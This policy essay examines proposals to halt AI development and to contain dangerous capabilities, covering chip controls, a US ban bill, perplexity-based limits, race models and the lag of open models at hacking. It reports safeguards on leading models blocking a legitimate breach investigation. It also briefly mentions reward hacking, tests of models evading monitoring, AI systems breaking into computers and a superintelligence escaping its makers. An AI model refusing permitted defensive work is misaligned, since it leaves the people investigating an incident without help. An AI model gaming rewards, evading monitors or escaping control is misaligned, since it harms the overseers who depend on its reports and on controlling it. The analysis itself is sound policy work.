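Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose halting AI development mainly by controlling computing power. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few dozen advanced factories make. Inspectors can count these chips, unlike ideas or copied files.

The three researchers rate how ready each tool is. The table gives a selection.

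| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips with built-in location tracking |
| Controlling production | Spotting new factories, shutting factories in a way rivals can check | Restricting equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
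| Limiting use | Setting limits on computing, imposing controls at data centres | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls inside chips, monitoring of home computers |
| Limiting research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | |

The crude tools for stopping AI development are mostly ready, but few of the finer ones are. Governments could close a factory or switch off a data centre fairly soon, but they could not yet rely on chips to enforce limits on what people run on them. A hasty halt would therefore probably stop a lot of harmless work.

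The task also grows with time. Before anyone has trained a dangerous system, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, governments have to control who can run or modify it, and they need a way to shut it down in an emergency.

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on computing. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs, and each year researchers halve the computing needed to reach a given ability. After five years, a legal run could produce a model that would have needed 32 times the cap when the treaty began. This is already a practical problem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. Because better methods weaken caps, Barnett and colleagues want to restrict some research as well.

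Their simplest plan is a moratorium on producing new advanced chips. Rival states could verify it from satellite images and electricity use, without inspecting data centres. The three think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without limits on research, if governments act soon enough. That now seems optimistic, because the leading models of 2026 run on chips that already exist, and developers would keep improving their methods.

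Tracking where researchers live and work is a lot to ask of a free country. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand government power, but argue that controlling a few physical inputs early could spare people heavier intrusion later. This argument is reasonable for chips but less convincing for research.

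### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, and a separate pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

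The bill's sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that when the bill was announced, its support was unclear and its full text had not been published.

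The definition is a weakness because it covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could read that as including models already on sale. The law would then require removal as well as refusal, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of superintelligence. The agency could order American companies to delete their copies, but not someone abroad who had downloaded one.

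### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits instead of a ban. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve.

They suggest perplexity as the main gauge. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI publishes it as a logarithm, and lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70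 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change came from how OpenAI measured the score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

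Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on this one. Developers calculate perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Much of a model's ability comes later, from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks.

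Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how such a limit could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and o3 scored 0.902, so a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on an index of general ability to GPT-4.5's 137, as IT之家 reports. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

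The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI wants other tests used alongside perplexity. Kaplan would rely mainly on those other tests, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would add auditors inside the companies. A limit that applied when either perplexity or tested ability passed a threshold would avoid the mistake with o3.

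More importantly, nobody has set a limit. Pachocki named no first threshold or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

### Why it is hard to hold back alone

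*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, models the incentives in a simple race between two countries. Each country chooses a careful or reckless pace for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The model uses variables instead of specific values, so the numbers here are only an illustration.

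Suppose the country that gets AGI first gains 100 and the other gains 20. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country has a 20 percent chance of being first. If either races, both lose 10 from the added risk of catastrophe. The table gives the expected result for Country 1, then for Country 2.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
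|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| Country 1 races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does, since it gets 74 instead of 60 if Country 2 holds back and 50 instead of 26 if Country 2 races. The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs.

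The outcome depends on comparing the shared cost with what a country gains by racing against a careful rival. Call the prizes *A* and *B*, the careful country's chance of winning *x*, and the shared cost *c*. The dilemma exists when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In the example the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24, and *c* is 10. If both countries came to believe that *c* was 30, racing against a careful rival would bring 54 instead of 74, and neither would want to abandon a joint decision to hold back. But a country that held back while its rival raced would get 6, compared with 30 if it raced too. Each would therefore hold back only if it was at least 80 percent sure (24 divided by 30) that the other would too. Inspections can provide that confidence. They wouldn't be enough by themselves in the original dilemma, because a country would be tempted to race even if it was certain that its rival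 was holding back.

Inspections can still help there if they allow a quick response, so the speed of detection matters as well as its reliability. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose both countries hold back until one is caught racing, after which both race permanently, and that racing and holding back bring the same income until AGI arrives. With the original numbers, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than about a 42 percent chance (10 divided by 24) of arriving before the other side responds. If the chance is 50 percent a year, a country that can hide its racing for a year does better by cheating. If inspectors would catch it within three months, the chance that AGI arrives first is only 16 percent, and the country does better by holding back.

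In the model, one racer is enough to create the whole risk, so fear of catastrophe gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival is racing. The argument against pausing alone depends heavily on that assumption. If a second racer added more than 24 to the shared loss, a country would do better to hold back even by itself. Pausing alone therefore makes more sense the more danger each extra reckless project adds.

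The model also makes restraint look more attractive than a real halt would be, because someone always builds AGI in it and holding back only means building carefully. With these numbers, two countries that stopped completely would each give up an expected gain of 60, so they would want to stop only if even careful development carried an expected harm of more than 60 to each of them. The model assumes that both sides have equal prospects and the same beliefs, but experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) caution against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race.

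Threats are another way to change the payoffs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that nobody could say when a rival's progress justified an attack. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation brings the most growth, but the two countries' incentives lead them to sabotage each other.

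### Who can leave

In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. An employee who resigns stops contributing to the hazard but remains exposed to it, and the company loses a cautious voice. A resignation can have a larger effect if it draws attention. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, its head of alignment science agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Within weeks Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were all calling for a slowdown, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Coxon's departure can hardly be the only reason, since AI systems had also been breaking into other companies' computers that summer.

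A company that stops developing its own models can't make its rivals stop. Amodei argues for staying in the race because a successful company can spread good practices. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place. The objection is good because recruits compare employers on more than whose model is best.

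Companies have taken partial steps. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the safety work is finished. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes that both companies kept releasing advanced models in the meantime.

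Companies may also need legal permission to stop together. Amodei wants a waiver from competition law, so that regulators don't treat a joint slowdown as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that any company that wants to slow down can do so, and suspects the leading firms of seeking protection from competitors. Sacks is right that a company needs no waiver to slow down alone, but the race model shows why it might accept a joint limit but refuse to slow down first.

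A state can stop every company on its territory at once. President Trump objects that only China would gain from a slowdown. This is probably too simple, since Anthropic accuses some Chinese companies of training on its models' answers. If the accusation is true, an American halt would also slow those companies by removing some of their training material. But Americans would still be exposed to whatever others built.

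Only states acting together could end that exposure. An agreement could begin without all of them, because a few countries host most of the advanced chip factories and large data centres. The first signatories would have to include both China and the United States, which currently distrust each other too much to rely on promises.

### Making it survivable to lose

A country that cannot stop the AI race could prepare to survive coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this to the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their Rideout strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy is modeled on the Cold War, when each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once it could survive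 one. Mazarr proposes something similar, with more emphasis on protecting power grids, networks and the public.

Rideout is a form of preparation, but it could also make restraint easier. In the race example, it would raise the prize for coming second. If that prize rose from 20 to 80, the gain from racing against a careful rival would fall from 24 to 6, below the shared cost of 10. The race would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would need to be only 60 percent sure that the other would hold back in order to hold back itself.

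Preparation can also encourage racing. If resilience cut the shared loss from 10 to 5, racing would again be the better choice, because a country that expects to survive an accident has less reason to avoid one. Rideout therefore supports restraint more when it protects against a rival's victory than when it protects against the shared dangers of haste.

The strategy seems to assume that the winner's lead will grow slowly enough for others to respond. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique, says the RAND paper expects the benefits of AGI to spread gradually and fast followers to catch up, and objects that self-improving AI could extend its lead faster than any government could adapt. Mazarr states the assumption openly, expecting superintelligence to arrive unevenly through a thousand small steps and many of its advantages to take years to appear. Testing discoveries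 and building factories do take time. But software doesn't need factories, and Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in its own training as soon as 2027.

Even if the gradual view is right, Rideout mainly addresses danger from other countries. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten both the winner and the loser.

### Have states ever given up a technology?

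The United States gave up biological weapons, which is evidence against the common objection to halting AI development that nobody ever relinquishes a powerful technology. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, the country destroyed its stocks, and as far as anyone knows, the decision has held. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, deaths that Moscow blamed on tainted meat. The Russian government admitted the programme in 1992.

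The American case disproves the claim that states never relinquish a technology. It was a fairly easy case, though, because a country with nuclear weapons gained little from anthrax, so the prize for racing, in the race model's terms, was small. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet case shows what can happen without them. Former Soviet officials have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, and a country that believes this has a reason to race even if it would prefer that neither country did.

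Superintelligence would be harder to give up than biological weapons because companies expect to make a great deal of money from it, whereas biological weapons had no consumer market. More hopefully, Barnett and colleagues think people could keep many of the benefits of narrow AI systems, which are built for particular tasks, during a halt. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly banned weapons but left medicine alone. Large chip factories are also much easier to see than a laboratory growing bacteria.

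### How would a halt end?

The proposals differ most on when AI development could resume. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Barnett and colleagues describe, would prevent superintelligence for two decades. Sanders and Casar would end their pause once the new agency had rules, but would never lift the ban. Sanders's earlier draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Pachocki would lift each limit when researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

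A halt could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but doesn't show that development is safe to resume. If it lasts until there is a law or a regulator, its end depends on politics, and a weak law could end it as easily as a strong one. A technical milestone is closest to the purpose of the halt, but someone has to judge whether researchers have met it. Companies losing money during the halt would want a lenient judge, while people who never want superintelligence would want a standard that no one could meet. Governments would do better to agree on the test and the testers before the halt begins, when nobody knows exactly whom the result will favour.

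Restarting development could also be dangerous. If researchers kept improving their methods and factories kept making chips while large training runs were illegal, developers could jump several years ahead when the ban ended. Safety teams would face much stronger models than the ones they had studied. Raising the limit on training runs in small steps or stopping chip production during the halt would reduce this danger.

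A halt might also end because someone broke it. The other parties would then have to respond before the violator finished a dangerous model, and how long that took would depend on the chips and skills still available. A long research ban might give the other parties more time by letting some unwritten skills fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected for nuclear weapons. But safety researchers learn many of the same skills, so a ban that also stopped their work could leave nobody able to tell when it was safe to start again.

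## How long can dangerous AI capabilities be contained?

While AI development continues, a company can keep a dangerous model's abilities to itself only until someone else builds a model that can do the same things, which currently takes months. The best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best public closed models overall, and open models are six to seven months behind at hacking. Nonproliferation, which is containment applied to a technology, aims to lengthen this delay by limiting who can obtain the technology. Some of its supporters want the limits to last indefinitely.

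### Why the number of people with access matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for strict containment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

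Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists did not know that before they did the research. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found an easy method that needed only a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred or for ransom, and others would have followed. Shelters and hospitals can help after one explosion but are of little use if the explosions keep coming.

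The danger from a weapon depends heavily on how many people have access to it. If each of them has a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, a million people create a 63 percent chance of at least one attack that year, while ten thousand create a 1 percent chance. Keeping the weapon from most people therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if the remaining holders can't be made more trustworthy.

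Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to know that it contains one. He considers drastic remedies. In one, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects someone starting to build a forbidden weapon. He acknowledges that a government could abuse such a system.

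AI fits this argument only partly. An attacker who gets a model's help in designing a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and software companies can repair the flaws that a hacking model finds. These obstacles make AI very different from the metal and glass example. But a single engineered pandemic could overwhelm any country's preparations, and future models may remove some of the obstacles. The argument is best read as a reason to contain a few specific capabilities very tightly, and it applies much less to AI in general.

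Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, similarly calls containment "the only answer", although the history he cites seems to point the other way. Suleyman (2024) argues in *Containment for AI* that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing the automobile, and the world has since acquired more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons a partial exception at best, and he expects AI to spread too.

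Needing containment does not make it possible, and the history of the printing press suggests that it isn't possible. Suleyman partly avoids this problem by using the word broadly. His containment includes regulation, technical safety, treaties and changes in company culture, and it covers dealing with the harm AI does as well as limiting its spread, so much of it is preparation. He wants societies to stay in control of a technology that will be everywhere. This is more achievable than restricting the technology to a few people, but it offers little help to someone worried about what a few thousand malicious people could do with it.

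### Chips, weights and safeguards

The debate over a halt included a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter rival states by threatening sabotage. They have a separate plan for terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict and who are therefore harder to deter with threats. This plan tries to limit what terrorists can obtain. It draws on existing controls on uranium, chemical ingredients and dangerous germs, and uses three methods.

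- **Chips.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium. They would track shipments, share information about suspicious orders, stop smuggling and require chips that can report where they are.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect their models' weights, and sensitive research, against hackers and disloyal staff.
- **Safeguards.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers are, as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

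Each lever blocks a different route to a dangerous model. A group could train its own, steal one, or misuse one that a company offers online, and it needs only one of these to work. If each route independently had a 90 percent chance of staying closed for a year, the chance of all three staying closed would be 73 percent. In defence in depth, by contrast, a hazard has to get through every layer, so adding even an imperfect layer helps. The levers do reinforce each other a little, because a thief who steals the weights of a very large model also needs many chips to run it.

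A group can also download a model. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree that American companies should keep openly releasing the weights of advanced models, but foreign companies release them too. The Trump administration appears to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An American rule could keep such models off American hosting sites and out of American companies, but not off servers abroad.

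These controls can also be evaded, and they have drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. Safeguards can hinder the people they are supposed to protect, because a request to analyse an attack can look very much like a request to plan one. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in that involved OpenAI's models, guardrails on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so the company used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

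### Frontier and fixed capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists do catastrophic damage but thinks Hendrycks and colleagues have chosen the wrong goal. Her argument depends on distinguishing the frontier from a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the best models can do at a given time, so it keeps moving. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid.

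The cost of building an AI model with any fixed level of capability falls over time because researchers find better methods and chips improve, even though building the most capable models costs more every year. Terrorists only need a model that is good enough for their purposes, so nonproliferation efforts aimed at them have to restrict a level of capability that keeps getting cheaper to reach.

A rule based on the number of chips can quickly fail as training requirements fall. Suppose the first model able to help a novice attack the grid takes 100,000 chips to train, and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. For the first four years, a government that inspects every cluster of more than 1,000 chips will catch anyone trying to reproduce the model. After five years about 400 chips are enough, and after eight years about 15. Inspectors would then have to visit small offices and,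 before long, people's homes.

Toner makes the same point with uranium. If building a bomb took less uranium, at lower enrichment, every year, governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. These requirements have not fallen that way, which is a large part of why nonproliferation has been workable at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend chip controls by pointing out that computing power and performance have a correlation of over 95 percent across the models they consider. This supports using the controls to limit the most advanced models. It is much weaker evidence that the controls can contain a particular capability, because the smallest training run that produces that capability can shrink even while bigger runs keep producing better models.

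#### How fast the cost falls

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12, which came out four months apart.

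Falls of 98 percent and 60 percent over similar periods do not give a reliable yearly rate. The figures are also advertised prices for running the models, so they include any profit the company takes. They don't measure the cost of training, which matters more to anyone building a model from scratch. But few attackers need to build their own once somebody has published a model. For them, the relevant cost is the price of running it, which is already low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

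Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The original frontier model might have needed a large data centre, but a model that matches it can run on a gaming computer, and police have no practical way to inspect all of those.

Toner's argument is compatible with a good deal of containment. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to build the enormous clusters that train frontier models, which could matter a lot for a race between states. Toner also says that her argument is about misuse by people, and she is less confident that adapting over time would work against AI systems that escape human control.

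### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models is a rough measure of how long containment lasts in practice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Other groups have measured the lag with different tests.

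| Test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, average of leading open models (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the difference between the three-month gap overall and the six- or seven-month gap in hacking comes from how they were measured. Epoch AI published its hacking figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, so the two figures cover different models as well as different skills. But the hacking gap could also really be larger, for several reasons.

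Attacks on real networks take many steps, and open models seem weaker at long tasks. One of the British institute's tests simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. The institute treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks because it has fewer such networks. It also cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

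Closed models also improved unusually fast at hacking in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, showed some of the largest jumps the institute has recorded. A jump like that puts open models further behind in that subject until open developers reproduce it.

Copying may work less well for hacking than for other skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, by the British institute and its American counterpart. The test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent, and Kimi K3 did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. This hypothesis is plausible because closed models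 refuse many hacking requests, so a rival that learns from their answers gets fewer examples.

The lag in hacking has probably not been stable either. The British institute measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In June, restricting access to the newest closed models still withheld some capability, because the best open model the institute had tested by then matched closed models from before the April jump. Some commentators prematurely thought that containment had already failed. For example, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model.

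#### When the clock starts and stops

All these figures are measured from the date a closed model becomes public. The developer may have seen the dangerous ability months earlier in an internal version. If it warns people then, they have more time than the table shows. Theft would leave them less time, since a stolen model could be in use long before any open model matched it.

Some people still can't run a powerful model after its weights are published, because they lack the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them at half a byte each would take about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal can rent that much, but renting leaves records and gives the provider a chance to notice. The same ability might reach ordinary computers several months later.

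Stricter controls may be starting to lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.AI delayed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres. American developers have also made distillation harder. The article estimates that the overall gap, now three to six months, could grow to about nine. Raschka's figure of 93 days shows no such change yet, and a forecast based on reported delays is fairly weak evidence. If the forecast is right, chip controls and better security add months to the lag rather than years.

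### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to contain a capability by filtering a model's training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. As Moonshot increased the model's later training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

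Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of it. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

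The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the unfiltered version had gained about 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. An attacker can also usually make more than three attempts, which would probably narrow the difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

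The effect was limited partly because hacking and programming overlap. A model that can analyze how a large program works and predict how it will handle unexpected input already has much of the skill needed to find a flaw. Removing the remaining hacking skill would probably also remove programming ability that customers pay for. Knowledge about pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, so Moonshot's result isn't a reason to give up on filtering in general.

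The cuts also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, so it kept anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its original data. A model that had never seen that material might do considerably worse, but building one would mean repeating the most expensive part of training. And because the weights are public, a skilled team can try to restore the missing ability with further training.

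Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, but it did not promise to make the model harmless. It seems to have met that aim. The company says better closed models had been public for at least three months, and by its own count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have led that model by nearly five points.

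But this limit rises with the frontier, while the danger comes from a fixed level of capability. Whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot's rule allows it to release a better one too. Even if every open developer followed the rule exactly, the ability to attack a particular power grid would still reach everybody a few months after it reached the customers of closed models. The rule can stop open developers from shortening that lag, but it can't keep any given ability contained.

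China's government may go further. In October it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws. If the final rules covered published weights, they could restrain companies that American law doesn't reach. But that would conflict with the commercial strategy of several of China's leading developers, so the government may well exempt them.

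### What enforcement would cost

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that nonproliferation would become more intrusive over time. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked as well as it has because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are widely known and capable adversaries can catch up within months.

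A government determined to keep a capability from spreading would therefore have to extend its controls from chip exports to published model weights, and then to the online services through which companies sell access. It might need to license each new model, and might even restrict where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance which of these steps they would refuse to take.

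Governments sometimes stop expanding restrictions or reverse them. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Toner's distinction makes the slippery slope argument stronger for AI. A rule that stays the same covers a smaller share of the dangerous activity every year, so a government that wants constant protection has to keep extending it.

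Training frontier AI still depends on the few factories that make advanced chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in denying that AI has a physical bottleneck. But they are right about any fixed level of capability, because the bottleneck becomes less restrictive each year until it hardly matters.

They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could defeat it. In the power grid example, where the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds a year, a discovery that cut it to a ninth would remove two years of protection at once. The harm would be greater if people had relied on the controls and neglected other precautions, as people who live behind levees often do.

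Containment is brittle, which is a good reason not to depend on it alone, but it can still be worth having while it lasts because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems. If they repair a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 73 percent are still open to attack after three months, 50 percent after six and a half, and 39 percent after nine. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access could help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner supports limited measures that delay the spread of a capability, and thinks many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The practical disagreement is then about how much intrusion each extra month of delay justifies.

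Containing dangerous AI capabilities for the first few months requires little sacrifice, because companies already keep their best models closed to sell access to them, and better security against theft protects their business as well as the public. Each further month imposes a greater burden. Adding three months with tighter chip controls mostly burdens chip companies and foreign developers, but adding three years would probably require governments to control what people publish and run on their own machines.

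Months of delay are valuable if defenders can use them, as they can with software flaws. In Bostrom's case of a weapon that no preparation could absorb, a seven-month delay would provide just seven months of safety, and only permanent containment would be enough. If the weapon depends on a fixed AI capability, falling costs make permanent containment the hardest kind to achieve without surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes. The better chance of stopping such a capability is before anyone trains the first model that has it.

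## Can society prepare before a dangerous AI capability spreads?

How much people can do with a few months of delay depends on the threat. They may only have to install an update to fix a software flaw, but a new virus may require them to invent a vaccine.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) split the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI models and on access to them act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call anything that acts on the last three "adaptation", which is nearly the same as preparation.

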